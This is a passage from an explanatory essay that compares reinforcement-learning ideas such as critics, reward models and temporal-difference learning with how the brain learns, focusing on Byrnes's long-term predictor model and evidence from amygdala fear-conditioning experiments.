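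Researchers disagree about what to call such a model. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) uses "process reward model" for a model that judges whether the current step is correct, and "value model" for one that forecasts eventual success. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) instead defines a step's quality as the probability that the final answer will be correct. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses the term for models that judge a step's correctness, but notes in a footnote that others use it for models that behave like value functions. *Reasoning Language Models* (2025) defines a reward model as one that predicts immediate reward, and describes the distinction between reward models and value models as often blurred in the literature.

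The disagreement is about more than words, because a step's value can differ from its correctness. Someone who writes 17 × 4 = 78 while working out 17 × 24 has made a mistake, but a good completer may notice it and still arrive at 408. In a hard problem, a correct step may get a label of 0 because the completer fails all eight times. *SCAN* (2025) attributes much of the noise in these labels to the completer's limitations. A stronger completer would give the same step a different label, just as the value of B depends on whether the learner tends to take the side exit. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that automatic step labels can still be worse than the judgements of people or language models, although filtering the labels for consensus helps.

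Innate reactions can produce labels with the same weakness. If a dog sees bread and eats it, saliva flows and the label for the sight of bread is positive. If the dog walks away, little or no saliva flows. In both cases the label comes from outside the predictor, but it depends on what the dog does next. A predictor trained on saliva would therefore learn about the dog's habits as well as about bread.

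### Value functions for signals other than reward

Temporal-difference learning works for any signal that a learner can measure at each step. If c stands for such a signal, the learner can estimate

c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + …

in the same way as it would estimate a sum of rewards. Researchers call this a *general value function*. *Towards model-free RL algorithms that scale well with unstructured data* (2023) defines one by three choices, which are the signal, the discount factor and the policy that the prediction assumes.

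*Representing Knowledge as Predictions (and State as Knowledge)* (Ring, 2021) describes an agent that predicts how many steps it will take to reach a wall. The signal is 1 for every step forward, and the prediction ends at the wall. Suppose the agent estimates 5 steps, moves forward once and now estimates 3. The target for the earlier estimate is 1 + 3 = 4, so the error is −1. The agent can also predict its chance of scoring a basket, with a signal of 0 throughout the throw and 1 at the end if the ball goes in. Ring stresses that the agent needs no labelled data, because its own senses supply the signal.

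The idea goes back to the study of conditioning. *Multi-timescale Nexting in a Reinforcement Learning Robot* (2011) points out that TD models of conditioning already allowed for more than one predicted signal. The paper extends this to huge numbers of signals of all kinds, each predicted over several time scales.

Salivation could be one such signal. If leaving C produced one drop of saliva instead of a reward of 1, the critic's calculations would stay the same, and it would still settle on 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The predictor would learn exactly as a critic does, but its output would be an amount of saliva, not a measure of how good or bad things are. A predictor of flinching could learn this way too, and its output would be highest when something unpleasant was coming. The rabbits that learned to close an inner eyelid are probably a real example, since their learning followed a TD-like rule but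 concerned a puff of air. Evidence of TD learning in the amygdala would therefore not by itself show that the amygdala estimates value.

Such a predictor may also act as a trigger, which is different from setting goals or forecasting success. *The Frost Hollow Experiments* (2022) turns one agent's learned predictions into signals for another agent, which it calls "Pavlovian signalling". Similarly, a predictor that starts saliva flowing before food arrives is useful to the body even if no policy ever learns from its output. The brain could also use one output for several purposes at once, in which case no single machine learning term would cover them all.

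### Comparisons between brain areas and machine learning

Adam Marblestone, who draws heavily on Byrnes, thinks of the learned predictors as classifiers, meaning programs that sort cases into categories. He told the podcaster Patel in December 2025 (*Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*) that when an animal flinches, a group of neurons in the amygdala learns to predict such flinches hundreds of milliseconds or seconds ahead. Its output then indicates whether the animal is about to flinch. Marblestone expects one such predictor for every innate variable that matters, such as whether salt is about to touch the tongue.

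This comparison rests mainly on what the neurons predict and where their labels come from, since the innate circuits provide the label that a flinch occurred. But Marblestone also describes the predictors as working like a reward model. An innate circuit might respond to something small and dark that moves quickly towards the skin, but it can't recognise the word "spider". If a predictor that takes its input from learned concepts recognises the word, the innate circuits can respond to a conversation about spiders as they would to a spider. Learned knowledge thus becomes part of the reward function. Marblestone discusses value functions separately, in connection with dopamine and the basal ganglia, a group of structures that includes the striatum.

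His description still doesn't specify the learning rule. A classifier that predicts flinches several seconds ahead could learn from whether a flinch occurs, or from its own estimate half a second later. It might predict equally well either way.

Beren Millidge, who writes about both neuroscience and machine learning, also thinks that the amygdala learns to predict brainstem reflexes from labels. But he uses "reward model" for the main groups of dopamine neurons in the midbrain. Byrnes asked why he didn't just call them reward. If innate circuits calculate the neurons' signal directly from food on the tongue, the signal is the reward itself. It comes from a reward model only if the brain has learned to produce it, including in situations where the innate circuits have never calculated it.

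No animal can experience the reward for every possible situation, so it has to generalise from the situations it has met. Millidge's *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* treats this as a simple supervised learning task, in which the brain uses past cortical activity and the accompanying rewards to predict the reward in a new state. An animal that plans needs such predictions because it has to judge outcomes it has only imagined.

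This is a good reason to expect a reward model somewhere in the brain, but dopamine neurons are an odd place for one. On the standard view, they signal a prediction error. Once a red light reliably comes three seconds before food, dopamine rises at the light, and the response to the food disappears. A reward model's output for food would stay high however well the animal expected it. The dopamine signal does train other areas, somewhat as a reward would, but it is closer to a TD error. One commenter on *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* also objected to the term because a reward model in the narrow sense predicts only immediate reward. The commenter attributed gut reactions to a thought to a learned value function instead.

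Byrnes raised a different objection, about the labels. Millidge explains empathy as a generalisation error, in which seeing someone else in pain is similar enough to being in pain that it triggers the same prediction. Byrnes replied that a predictor trained on labels should unlearn this. Suppose eating chocolate is the reward, and the predictor outputs 0.6 when someone else eats some. The observer gets no chocolate, so the label is 0. With a learning rate of 0.5, the prediction falls to 0.3, then to 0.15, and soon to almost nothing. Yet adults still feel empathy. One answer in the discussion was that people do lose some of it with experience. Byrnes prefers the idea that the brain recognises these moments and withholds the correction. The predictor would then get outside labels only part of the time, which would bring it closer to his own model.

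Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, compares emotions to the critic but doesn't name a brain area. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever — We're moving from the age of scaling*, that emotion should be "some kind of a value function thing". He added that machine learning has no great analogy for emotion at the moment, because value functions aren't prominent in current practice. In his chess example of a value function, a player who loses a piece knows at once that something has gone wrong, without finishing the game. The comparison therefore rests on forecasting success.

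As evidence, Sutskever recalled reading about a person who lost all emotion after brain damage. The person still spoke well and could solve small puzzles, but took hours to decide which socks to wear and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suggested that emotions modulate the human value function in some way that evolution has hardcoded.

The case does not fit a critic neatly. Sutskever also told Patel that a system without a value function can do anything that a system with one can, only more slowly. This is true of learning, because a policy can also learn from final rewards. But the person with brain damage had trouble choosing socks at all, not just learning about them, which suggests that emotion supplies something people use when they decide. The brain could be comparing value estimates for the options, but it could also be comparing a reward model's predictions for them. And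 if evolution hardcoded part of the emotional response, that part is more like reward than like a critic, which has to learn its forecasts.

### The heroin objection

Seth Herd, a neuroscientist who has worked on models of the dopamine system, goes further than Sutskever. He thinks the amygdala and related areas beneath the cortex together act much like a critic, while the basal ganglia act like an actor. He applies this even to abstract ideas. He thinks that when people say they value freedom, their concept of freedom triggers dopamine release, and their "values" are much the same as values in reinforcement learning. He acknowledges that the direct evidence comes mostly from animals doing short, simple tasks.

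Herd thinks Byrnes's learned predictors are roughly what he calls the critic. That description fits a predictor of reward, but Byrnes also has predictors of salivation, flinching and much else, which don't estimate reward. Herd's evidence also leaves some questions open. For example, a cue that precedes reward half the time produces about half as much dopamine as one that always does. A predictor trained on labels with the delta rule would also settle at around half, so the result doesn't favour bootstrapping.

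One reader objected that heroin would strongly excite their reward system, yet it would be wrong to say they prefer heroin. The critic governs what the actor learns, but the person may not currently want something the critic would respond to. If we could study someone's reward circuitry apart from the rest of the brain, we would conclude that they value heroin. According to the objection, the information that they don't is in the actor, which formed its habits over a life without the drug.

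The A-B-C learner can get into the same position. Suppose that the side exit at B now gives a reward of 10, but the learner has always gone on to C. The critic's estimate for B stays at 0.9, and nothing causes the actor to change. If the learner takes the exit once, the TD error is 10 − 0.9 = +9.1. With a learning rate of 0.5, the estimate for B rises to 5.45, and the actor becomes much more likely to take the exit again. The exit's reward was 10 throughout, but it had no effect on the learner's behaviour until the learner received it.

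Herd agreed that the actor controls much of what people do, but replied that the critic has trained it to act as it does, apart from errors of generalisation. He also thinks the critic directly controls behaviour when people consider an outcome before they act, because it estimates how good that outcome would be. Someone deciding whether to take heroin may expect it to be wonderful if they think only about the high, but has to add a very negative estimate if they also think about withdrawal and decline. Herd attributes his own lack of interest in heroin to a strong preference not to live like the addicts in *Trainspotting*.

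A long-term forecast can differ greatly from an immediate reward. Suppose that heroin gives a reward of 10 on the next step and −1 on each of the fifty steps after that. A perfectly trained predictor of immediate reward (γ = 0) would rate heroin at 10. With γ at 0.95, the later losses add up to about −17.5 after discounting, so a perfectly trained critic would rate it at about −7.5.

Someone who has never tried heroin has had no chance to train either predictor on it. The objection conflates the strong response the innate reward circuits would have after the drug arrived with the critic's estimate beforehand. That estimate is a guess based on other experience, including what the person has heard and read, and it may well be negative. The example therefore refutes the view that people want whatever their reward circuits would respond to, but not the view that people's preferences follow their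 critic's current estimates. Reward sets a goal by determining what experience will teach, but what a person pursues today depends on forecasts and habits shaped by earlier experience.

Herd and the objector also disagreed about where the new preference would be if the person became addicted. The objector thought it would be in the actor. Herd expected it to be in both the actor and the critic, with the critic probably updating faster. This matters to him because he hopes engineers could set an AI system's goals by editing its critic. If the actor holds some of those goals, the system's old habits would remain after such an edit until further training changed them.

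In someone who has never taken heroin, any response of the amygdala to the idea of it must also be a guess. The guess could still be used the way a reward model's output is. If the innate circuits treat a prediction of disgust as bad in itself, the person learns to avoid even the thought of heroin, without ever finding out whether the prediction was right.

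## A predictor corrected by innate reactions and otherwise by itself

In Byrnes's model, innate circuits give a learned predictor the correct answer only some of the time. The rest of the time, they send the predictor's own output back to it as the training target. Byrnes calls this a *long-term predictor* and describes it as a hybrid of supervised learning and temporal-difference learning.

### The digestive-enzyme circuit

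Byrnes's main example is a predictor that controls digestive enzymes. An animal digests faster if it starts making them before the food arrives. He says he knows little about the real physiology and uses enzymes only as a toy example.

The circuit contains a *short-term predictor*, a group of neurons that learns to predict what its training signal will be a moment later, say 0.3 seconds. Its input, which Byrnes calls *context*, can be any activity elsewhere in the brain, including sights, smells and plans. Much of this input is irrelevant, so the learning rule has to find the parts that help. If the predictor received labels from outside at every moment, this would be ordinary supervised learning with a very short horizon, which is long enough for a golfer to learn to flinch just before a ball hits them.

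The predictor's output goes to innate circuits that contain a switch. The switch determines how much enzyme the body makes, and the same amount goes back to the predictor as its training signal. Usually the switch is in defer-to-predictor mode, so the body makes the amount the predictor outputs. The switch flips to override the predictor in two situations. The innate circuits raise production if the animal is eating and doesn't have enough enzymes, and they stop production if it has been high for a long time and no food has come. During an override, the predictor receives the new amount as its label.

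Byrnes compares override mode to supervised learning and to innate reactions such as salivating with food in the mouth. He compares defer-to-predictor mode to TD learning and to a self-fulfilling prophecy. For example, someone holding a cracker expects to salivate, and that expectation starts the saliva. The innate circuits can defer to the predictor on one signal, such as goosebumps, while overriding it on another, such as enzymes. Byrnes thinks a weighted average of the two modes is more likely than an all-or-nothing switch.

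A predictor can learn from its own output because the 0.3-second delay makes the target for each output the one that comes slightly later. If the context changes in between, the two outputs may differ, and the predictor then moves its earlier output towards the later one. If the context stays the same, there is no error.

### The same rule in a critic's notation

Byrnes explains his circuit in words and diagrams. It can also be put as a formula. Let P(t) be the output at time t, with time counted in steps of 0.3 seconds:

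target for P(t) = R, if an override with the correct answer R occurs at t + 1

target for P(t) = P(t + 1), otherwise

The predictor then moves part of the way towards the target, as in the delta rule. A critic's target is r + γV(next state). The two targets are identical if r = R and γ = 0 at every override, and r = 0 and γ = 1 at every other step. Byrnes does not derive this, but his description implies that the long-term predictor is a TD learner whose discount factor is always 0 or 1. The label at the next override counts in full, however far ahead it is, and nothing after that override counts.

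Reinforcement learning already allows the discount factor, γ, to vary. *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016) lets it depend on the transition from one state to the next. In one of the paper's examples, an agent moves along a chain of three states and returns from the last directly to the first. Setting γ to 0 on the return and 1 elsewhere ends the prediction at the return, although the agent carries on. Similarly, in Byrnes's model, the override at a meal ends the prediction that led up to it, although the animal's life goes on.

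One step before an override, the target is R, so the output approaches the average R for that situation. Two steps before the override, the target is the output from the following step, and so on backwards. Eventually the output at every moment should equal the expected value of the next override. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, proved a result of this form for sequences that end in a single outcome, with each prediction trained towards the next one and the last towards the outcome.

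Sutton's proof covers linear predictors with a small learning rate, and it requires every sequence to end. This last condition matters for Byrnes's circuit because, if overrides never came, any constant output would match its own target.

We can apply the rule to the learner that passes through states A, B and C, with an override of 1 on leaving C and a learning rate of 0.5. The output for C rises to 0.5 on the first pass, B reaches 0.25 on the second and A reaches 0.125 on the third. All three outputs converge to 1, whereas the critic's values with γ at 0.9 converged to 0.81 for A, 0.9 for B and 1 for C. If the learner takes the side exit at B half the time and gets an override of 0 there, the outputs for A and B converge to 0.5.

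The same averaging applies to enzymes. Suppose every override sets production to either 0 or 10, and the next override is a hundred times more likely to set it to 10 than to 0. The output will be about 9.9, and the last bit of production will start only when food is in the mouth. Byrnes compares this to a heart that races before something frightening appears, then races still faster when it does.

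Training on a later output can be better than waiting for the outcome, as it was for the driver who joined a familiar motorway. But Sutton points out that it can also mislead. Suppose a position in a board game usually leads to defeat, but always leads to victory when it follows a certain other position. A TD learner will tend to underrate that earlier position.

### When nothing changes

Byrnes illustrates a static situation with a story told by the psychiatrist David Burns. As a schoolboy, Burns wanted to join the stage crew for a play but was afraid of heights. His drama teacher set up a 12-foot ladder and told him to stand at the top until the fear went away. He stood there terrified for about ten minutes, and a few minutes later the fear suddenly disappeared. Afterwards he loved climbing ladders.

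According to Byrnes, the height made a learned predictor output strong fear, and the innate circuits deferred to it. Burns's surroundings and thoughts hardly changed, so the predictor's output kept matching its target, with no error for about 3,000 steps. Then an innate circuit overrode the fear, because nothing was happening and the body could not keep burning energy. The predictor was still outputting fear, but its target was now calm, so it began to change. Byrnes thinks it helped that Burns stayed on the ladder for a while after he calmed down. If someone had taken him down as soon as his fear stopped, Byrnes would be much less confident that the cure would last.

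If the predictor were a critic with ordinary discounting, Burns's fear should have faded gradually. When no reward or punishment arrives, such a critic's target is always slightly smaller than its current estimate. If γ is 0.99 and the learning rate is 0.1, the estimate shrinks by 0.1 per cent at each step, and after 3,000 steps only 5 per cent of it is left. Burns's fear ended suddenly, which fits an override better. But this is one man's memory of his schooldays, and a reassuring thought could also have ended the fear suddenly by changing the context.

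### Ideas that last from the plan to the outcome

In the A-B-C example, the override took three passes to affect A because each pass carries the information back by only one step, a limitation Sutton noted in 1988. This seems far too slow for a predictor with steps of 0.3 seconds. A month contains nearly nine million such steps, so learning to plan a holiday a month ahead would take nearly nine million holidays, and people learn to do it from far fewer.

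In Byrnes's account, the predictor's inputs include ideas such as "I'm getting lunch." Someone who takes a bus to a restaurant has this idea in mind during the ride and still has it at the first bite. The override at that bite strengthens the connection from the idea to the predictor. On the next trip, the stronger connection raises the predictor's output as soon as the person thinks of lunch.

Suppose this idea is the only input, its connection starts with a strength of 0, and the override at the first bite is 10. With a learning rate of 0.5, the strength is 5 after one lunch. On the second trip, the output is therefore 5 from the start of a ten-minute ride, without the prediction having to propagate back through 2,000 steps.

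Defer-to-predictor mode protects this learning. In Byrnes's circuit, the output stays steady while the idea stays active, so the ride produces no errors. If the innate circuits instead signalled the body's actual need for enzymes at every step, the predictor would receive about 2,000 labels of 0 during the ride, and even a learning rate of 0.001 would erase 86 per cent of the connection's strength.

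A predictor that stopped learning between overrides would also keep the connection, so producing enzymes ten minutes early doesn't prove that the brain bootstraps. Bootstrapping makes a difference when one idea gives way to another, for example when a street sign reminds someone of a restaurant and they decide to have lunch there. The predictor's output rises at the thought of lunch, and this higher output becomes the target for the moment they saw the sign.

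The solution also relies on the cortex to form the right idea and keep it active. An animal that passes through a series of situations with nothing in common would still have to learn one step at a time. An ordinary critic would also learn faster if it received such ideas as inputs, so the faster learning isn't evidence for Byrnes's rule over the textbook one.

Sometimes a thought is unrelated to the one before it. Byrnes imagines doing maths homework outside and considering whether to take the square root of both sides of an equation. A fifth of a second later, his phone alarm reminds him of an appointment. How pleasant the appointment is has no bearing on whether taking the square root was a good idea. In June 2026 he therefore added a proposal that the brain briefly sets the learning rate to zero at such moments, which he calls "TD learning with sporadic power outages". He suspects that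 cholinergic interneurons, a type of cell in the striatum, stop the learning by pausing their activity. This would also let people put a half-finished plan aside without learning that the plan was bad.

### The next override or the sum of all rewards

Suppose an animal will get a snack worth 1 and later one worth 3. Before the first snack, Byrnes's predictor outputs 1, the value of the next override. A critic that doesn't discount outputs the sum, 4. After the first snack, both output 3. Byrnes calls his version the *switch* and the textbook version *summation*.

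The difference can affect choices. If the animal could have a single snack worth 2 instead, it would prefer that snack to the pair under the switch, because 2 is more than 1, but would prefer the pair under the sum. White found a similar problem with a simulated taxi, which had to pick up a passenger and drive to a destination. Each step carried a penalty, and each turn carried an extra one, which doubled with a passenger on board. With γ at 0 for the pickup, the taxi made as few turns as possible on the way to the passenger, then had to make turns at the doubled penalty, and scored −8 in total. With γ at 0.1 for the pickup, it approached from a better direction and scored −7.7.

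Byrnes answers this kind of worry with the example of someone who wants to eat a jelly bean but knows that if they do, a monster will bite off their arm tomorrow. The next override would be a pleasant taste, but the person doesn't eat the jelly bean, because the plan seems bad when they think about tomorrow. Byrnes concludes that brains can plan ahead without summing rewards. However, this kind of foresight only covers consequences the person thinks of. It wouldn't help White's taxi, which had no way to simulate the rest of its trip.

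In some tasks the two versions agree. AlphaGo, which learned to play Go, received a reward only at the end of a game, +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Every earlier move has a reward of 0 in the summation version and no reward in the switch version. In other tasks, the difference between a reward of 0 and no reward matters. When the innate circuits stop enzyme production, the override of 0 in the switch version pulls the predictor's output down to 0, whereas a reward of 0 in the summation version leaves the target at γ times the next value.

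Byrnes's main argument for the switch is that when he stubs his toe, it sometimes hurts for 20 seconds and sometimes for 40, but the longer pain doesn't seem twice as bad. Five minutes later he wouldn't remember which was which. If each second of pain counts as −1, the undiscounted sums are −20 and −40, while the switch gives −1 both times. He connects this with the peak-end rule, which says that people judge a past experience mostly by its most intense moment and its end.

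The argument is fairly weak. It concerns how people remember pain, whereas a critic's estimate is a forecast, and there are more than two candidates. Byrnes writes that papers on reinforcement learning universally use the sum, but Sutton started with a single final outcome and introduced running totals later in the paper, as an extension. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapts standard algorithms to other quantities that a learner can calculate one reward at a time, such as the maximum, the minimum and the mean. For the two snacks, the maximum is 3 and the mean is 2. Both stubbed toes would also get the same rating under a rule based on the worst moment, so the example is evidence against a plain sum but not specifically for the switch.

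Byrnes points out a further weakness. The switch and the sum can imitate each other if the reward is allowed to depend on the value estimate. He doesn't show how, but here is one way. Without discounting, a summing critic's target is r + V(next state). If the innate circuits set r to R − V(next state), the target becomes R, just as in the switch. For the first snack, R is 1 and the next value is 3, so r is −2 and the target is −2 + 3 = 1. A switch can likewise imitate the sum if its override is R + V(next state), which gives a target of 1 + 3 = 4.

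*Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a related method, in which each reward depends on a stored record of earlier rewards. If the goal is to maximise the smallest of the rewards 3 and 1, the first reward stays at 3 and the second becomes −2, the change in the minimum. The ordinary sum is then 1, which is the minimum. So an experimenter who knew only an animal's predictions could not tell which rule its brain used, and would have to measure the reward signal separately. Byrnes doesn't think the choice matters much for his larger theory. He expects the brain to do something much closer to the switch, though not exactly either one.

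### Valence

One of Byrnes's long-term predictors predicts valence, the signal of how good or bad the current thought is. The predictor's output is a guess, which the innate circuits either keep or replace. Byrnes calls the result the actual valence. If it is high, the thought stays and can lead to action, and if it is very negative, another thought takes its place.

In his example, he is cold and thinks of fetching a sweater from upstairs, a thirty-second walk. While he is on the stairs, the innate circuits that respond to warmth and touch receive no evidence either way, so the predictor's positive guess sets the valence and he keeps walking. Once the sweater is on, those circuits override the guess with a positive valence. Valence therefore acts like a value before the override and like a reward during it.

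A textbook actor-critic system keeps reward and value separate. In Byrnes's model, the valence guess made on the stairs itself determines whether the thought continues, much as a reward model's output is used in place of a real reward. But the sweater can still correct the guess. If it was too high, the override at the top of the stairs lowers it, and bootstrapping then lowers the earlier guesses. In this respect, an error in the valence guess is like an error in a critic, not one in a reward model.

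The override may depend on what the brain has learned. Byrnes gives the example of laughter, which he thinks innate circuits produce in response to a certain mixture of arousal and calm. When a person alone in bed laughs at a funny thought, these circuits override the valence guess with a positive value. The learned predictors of arousal and calm have helped set this value, which is the label for the valence predictor. They are doing part of a reward model's job, and the valence predictor learns from the label as a critic would. On this account, some of a brain's learned predictors could be reward models and others critics.

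### Overrides that depend on the output

Sutton's proof assumes that the predictions don't affect the outcome, as a weather forecast doesn't affect the weather. A reader pointed out to Byrnes that enzyme production is different, because the innate circuits stop it only if the body has made too much. An hour after a meal, the predictor's output should be low. But if it is low, the next override will probably come at the next meal and set production high. So a predictor that correctly outputs how much enzyme the body needs seems to mispredict the next override.

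Byrnes replied that we should look at where learning ends up. Suppose the context is always the same and the output is 2 on a scale from 0 to 10. This is usually too much, so 90 per cent of overrides set production to 0 and the rest set it to 10. The overrides average 1, so the output drifts down. At 1.8, 85 per cent of overrides are zeros and the average is 1.5. At 1.7, 83 per cent are zeros, and learning stops because the output equals the average of the overrides it helps to cause.

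He kept the word "prediction" but agreed that it needs explaining, since it suggests an event that would happen anyway. His reply doesn't fully answer the reader, who was concerned with a need that changes predictably over several hours, because the numbers are for a context that never changes. A match between the output and the average override can also be trivial. If every override copied the current output, the predictor would keep its starting value, and the two would match whatever that value was.

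Another reader asked why the output should be steady between overrides, since a wave that repeats every 0.3 seconds also matches a copy of itself from 0.3 seconds later and so produces no error. Byrnes agreed about the error but thought such waves unlikely. The predictor calculates its output from the context, so when the context is constant, the output can change only as fast as the connections between neurons do, and he expects those to change slowly. Both of his replies are based on reasoning about the circuit, which he hasn't simulated.

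The anatomy is also uncertain. Byrnes places most of the short-term predictors in the striatum and parts of the amygdala, and he thinks dopamine neurons carry the training signal back to them. He has changed the details several times since 2022. He considers the experimental evidence consistent with his model but admits it isn't "super-solid".

One direct test would be to record from a group of these cells and the dopamine neurons that train it while an animal waits for food. If dopamine carries the target itself, it should follow the cells' own output during the wait and differ from it when an override arrives. Byrnes leaves open whether dopamine carries the error instead. If it does, it should stay near its resting level while the output is steady and change when new information or an override arrives.

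## Evidence from the amygdala

Fear experiments show fairly directly how the amygdala learns, because the experimenter controls exactly when the pain occurs. In a typical experiment, a rat hears a tone that ends with a brief electric shock to its feet, and it soon freezes whenever it hears the tone. The shock signal reaches the amygdala through the brainstem, where researchers can record, block or imitate it.

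### From the shock to the amygdala

The periaqueductal gray is a brainstem area involved in innate freezing and escape. Its dorsolateral part drives escape, and its ventrolateral part drives freezing. In *Functional organization of the midbrain periaqueductal gray for regulating aversive memory formation*, Yeh, Ozawa and Johansen (2021) played rats a 20-second tone three times, ending each tone with a one-second shock, and used light to switch off one part or the other during the shocks. A day later, rats whose dorsolateral part had been off during the shocks froze less at the tone than rats that had received the same light about a minute after each shock. Switching off the ventrolateral part made no clear difference.

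Activity in the dorsolateral periaqueductal gray can replace the shock. In *The Dorsolateral Periaqueductal Gray and Its Role in Mediating Fear Learning*, Kincheski, Mota-Ortiz and colleagues (2012) paired a smell with injecting NMDA, a chemical that excites neurons, into this area, and the rats learned to fear the smell. So innate circuits supply a teaching signal from outside the amygdala, which a predictor trained on labels needs.

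It is less clear what this signal is a label for. Zitovich's puppies salivated first at the taste of bread and later at the sight of it, so their innate and learned reactions were the same. But the dorsolateral part produces escape, and the rats later froze. A predictor that copied the reaction to the shock would have made them run. Yeh and colleagues leave open whether the cells that drive learning signal pain, escape or both. When they switched off only the dorsolateral cells that send fibres to one part of the thalamus, a relay structure in the middle of the brain, rats learned less, but rats that had already learned froze as much as before. These cells therefore contribute to learning but aren't needed for the learned reaction. The label may be for something more general, such as pain, and innate circuits may then determine whether the rat freezes or escapes.

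The teaching signal also changes as the rat learns. *Neural substrates for expectation-modulated fear learning in the amygdala and periaqueductal gray* (Tarpley, Blair and colleagues, 2010) reports recordings from neurons in both areas during fear conditioning. The shock excited neurons in both areas, but less so once the rat expected it. When the researchers inactivated the periaqueductal gray with a drug, the amygdala responded less to the shock and the rats learned less. The recorded responses look more like a prediction error than a label, because a label would have stayed the same size.

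The amygdala seems to do part of the subtraction through a loop to the midbrain, which Ozawa, Ycu and colleagues (2017) traced in *A feedback neural circuit for calibrating aversive memory strength*. As Yeh and colleagues describe it, a well-learned tone activates the ventrolateral periaqueductal gray through the central amygdala. The ventrolateral cells then signal brainstem sites that dampen pain, so the shock has less effect on the dorsolateral part and on the amygdala. Inhibiting these cells strengthens fear learning. This need not conflict with Yeh and colleagues' result for the ventrolateral part, because their rats had only three pairings, and an animal that barely expects the shock has little to subtract. In Neuroscience News' *The Power of Expectation Can Restrain Hyper-Emotional Memories in the Brain*, Johansen points out that the feedback acts very early in the pain pathway, so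 many brain areas can receive the same prediction error.

This resembles the loop in Byrnes's model, since the predictor's output travels down to innate circuits and affects the training signal that comes back. In his defer-to-predictor mode, though, the innate circuits return the output as the new target, whereas here they subtract it from the incoming pain. The two arrangements can produce the same learning if the amygdala receives the error here and calculates it in Byrnes's model. Neither result shows whether the amygdala bootstraps, because a critic and a predictor trained on labels have nearly the same error at the moment of the shock. Their errors differ at the start of the tone.

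### Learning about one cue from another

When a frightening tone starts unexpectedly, a critic has a TD error to learn from, but a predictor trained only on shocks does not. Second-order conditioning depends on learning when a familiar cue like this starts. For example, Pavlov's dog learned to salivate at a black square that came before a familiar metronome. Drugs that block activity or certain receptors in the basolateral amygdala interfere with this kind of learning, so the amygdala takes part in it. *The Basolateral Amygdala*, a review by Sepahvand, Power and colleagues (2023), puts this area at the core of the network responsible.

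But the dog's reaction to the metronome could itself have been the label. Park, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Parabrachial Calca neurons mediate second-order conditioning*, tested something close to this in mice. They studied Calca neurons, a group of brainstem neurons named after a gene they express. These neurons respond to many kinds of pain and danger and send signals to the central amygdala. Activating them makes mice freeze, so they act as a general alarm.

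On the first training day, mice saw a 10-second light ten times, each time ending with a shock. The next day they heard a tone four times, each time followed half a second later by the light, with no shocks. On the third day the tone alone made them freeze, about 66 per cent as much as the light had. Mice didn't learn to fear the tone if it came after the light, together with it or 30 seconds before it.

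The alarm neurons' responses changed as the mice learned. On the first training day, 81 per cent of the recorded neurons responded to the shock. The next day 44 per cent responded to the light, and on the test day 41 per cent responded to the tone, which had never come before a shock. Park and colleagues used a drug to inhibit these neurons in other mice while the tone and light occurred together. These mice froze at the light as much as untreated mice did, but when they heard the tone a day later, they froze 44 per cent less than the comparison group.

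The mice froze normally at the light but didn't learn normally about the tone, so freezing can't be the whole label. At least part of the teaching signal came from the alarm neurons. The result also counts against a critic that works entirely inside the amygdala, because such a critic could have used its own estimate for the light without help from the brainstem. The finding is closer to Byrnes's proposal, in which a learned prediction reaches innate circuits and returns as a label. Park and colleagues describe the alarm as a substitute for the shock.

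A critic could still work this way if the alarm neurons carried its TD error. Park and colleagues compare them to dopamine neurons, which also begin to respond to cues that predict reward. One could test this by checking whether the response to the shock shrinks as the light comes to predict it. The 81 per cent figure is based on an average over all ten pairings, so it can't show such a change. Some learning also survived the treatment, perhaps because other pathways carry the same signal. Freezing could also be responsible for some of it.

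The timing of the learning doesn't fit either simple rule very well. In the mice, the neurons' response to the tone did not increase during the four pairings and appeared only the next day. Mice that Park and colleagues tested an hour after the pairings showed no significant fear of the tone. In both a TD model and a delta-rule model with the alarm as the label, the estimate for the tone rises immediately after the first pairing. The new memory may affect behaviour only after sleep or some slower process in the cells. Another laboratory found short-term second-order memories in rats when it measured how strongly they startled, so the delay may depend on the reaction measured.

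The animal's reaction may matter more in some procedures than in others. According to *Cortical Contributions to Higher-Order Conditioning*, animals seem to link the new cue to the response that the old cue triggers if the new cue comes first, but to link one cue to the other if both come together. The response could include the alarm, not just movement.

Second-order conditioning can also make a cue reinforce behavior, in addition to triggering a reaction. *Preconditioned cues have no value* reports two experiments that differed mainly in the order of training. In the first, rats learned that cue A came before cue B, and then that B came before sugar pellets. In the second, they learned about the pellets first. Cue A reinforced lever pressing only in the second experiment, where B already predicted sugar when the rats learned that A came before it.

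TD learning explains the difference. If B already has a value of 1, the learning rate is 0.5 and γ is 0.9, one pairing raises A's value from 0 to 0.45. If the pairing of A and B comes first, B's value is 0, so A's value stays at 0. It isn't updated when B later gains value, because A is absent. But a predictor trained on whatever response B triggers would show the same difference, because B triggers little or no food-related response before the rats have learned about the pellets. The lever pressing does show that A gained something general enough to reinforce a new action, which a predictor that only made the rats salivate could not do by itself.

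Opioids in the ventrolateral periaqueductal gray, part of the brain's pain-dampening system, limit fear learning, and the drug naloxone blocks their receptors. *The Opioid Receptor Antagonist Naloxone Enhances First-Order Fear Conditioning, Second-Order Fear Conditioning* reports that naloxone strengthens both kinds of conditioning in rats. The effect on second-order conditioning can't come from a more painful shock, because no shock is given when the two cues are paired. Both kinds of learning may therefore share a teaching signal that opioids normally reduce. But naloxone also strengthened preconditioning, in which the two cues are paired before either is frightening, so it may affect learning more broadly.

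### One reaction or several

If each predictor in the amygdala handled one reaction, damage to the circuit for that reaction should leave other reactions intact. In *Lesions of Periaqueductal Gray Dissociate-Conditioned Freezing From Conditioned Suppression Behavior in Rats*, Amorapanth, Nader and LeDoux trained rats to press a bar for food and then to fear a tone. After the researchers damaged the periaqueductal gray, the rats no longer froze at the tone but still stopped pressing. Kamin's measure, the drop in bar pressing, was therefore not just an indirect measure of freezing. The tone could have affected two predictors, one for each reaction, or a single estimate of danger that both reactions depend on.

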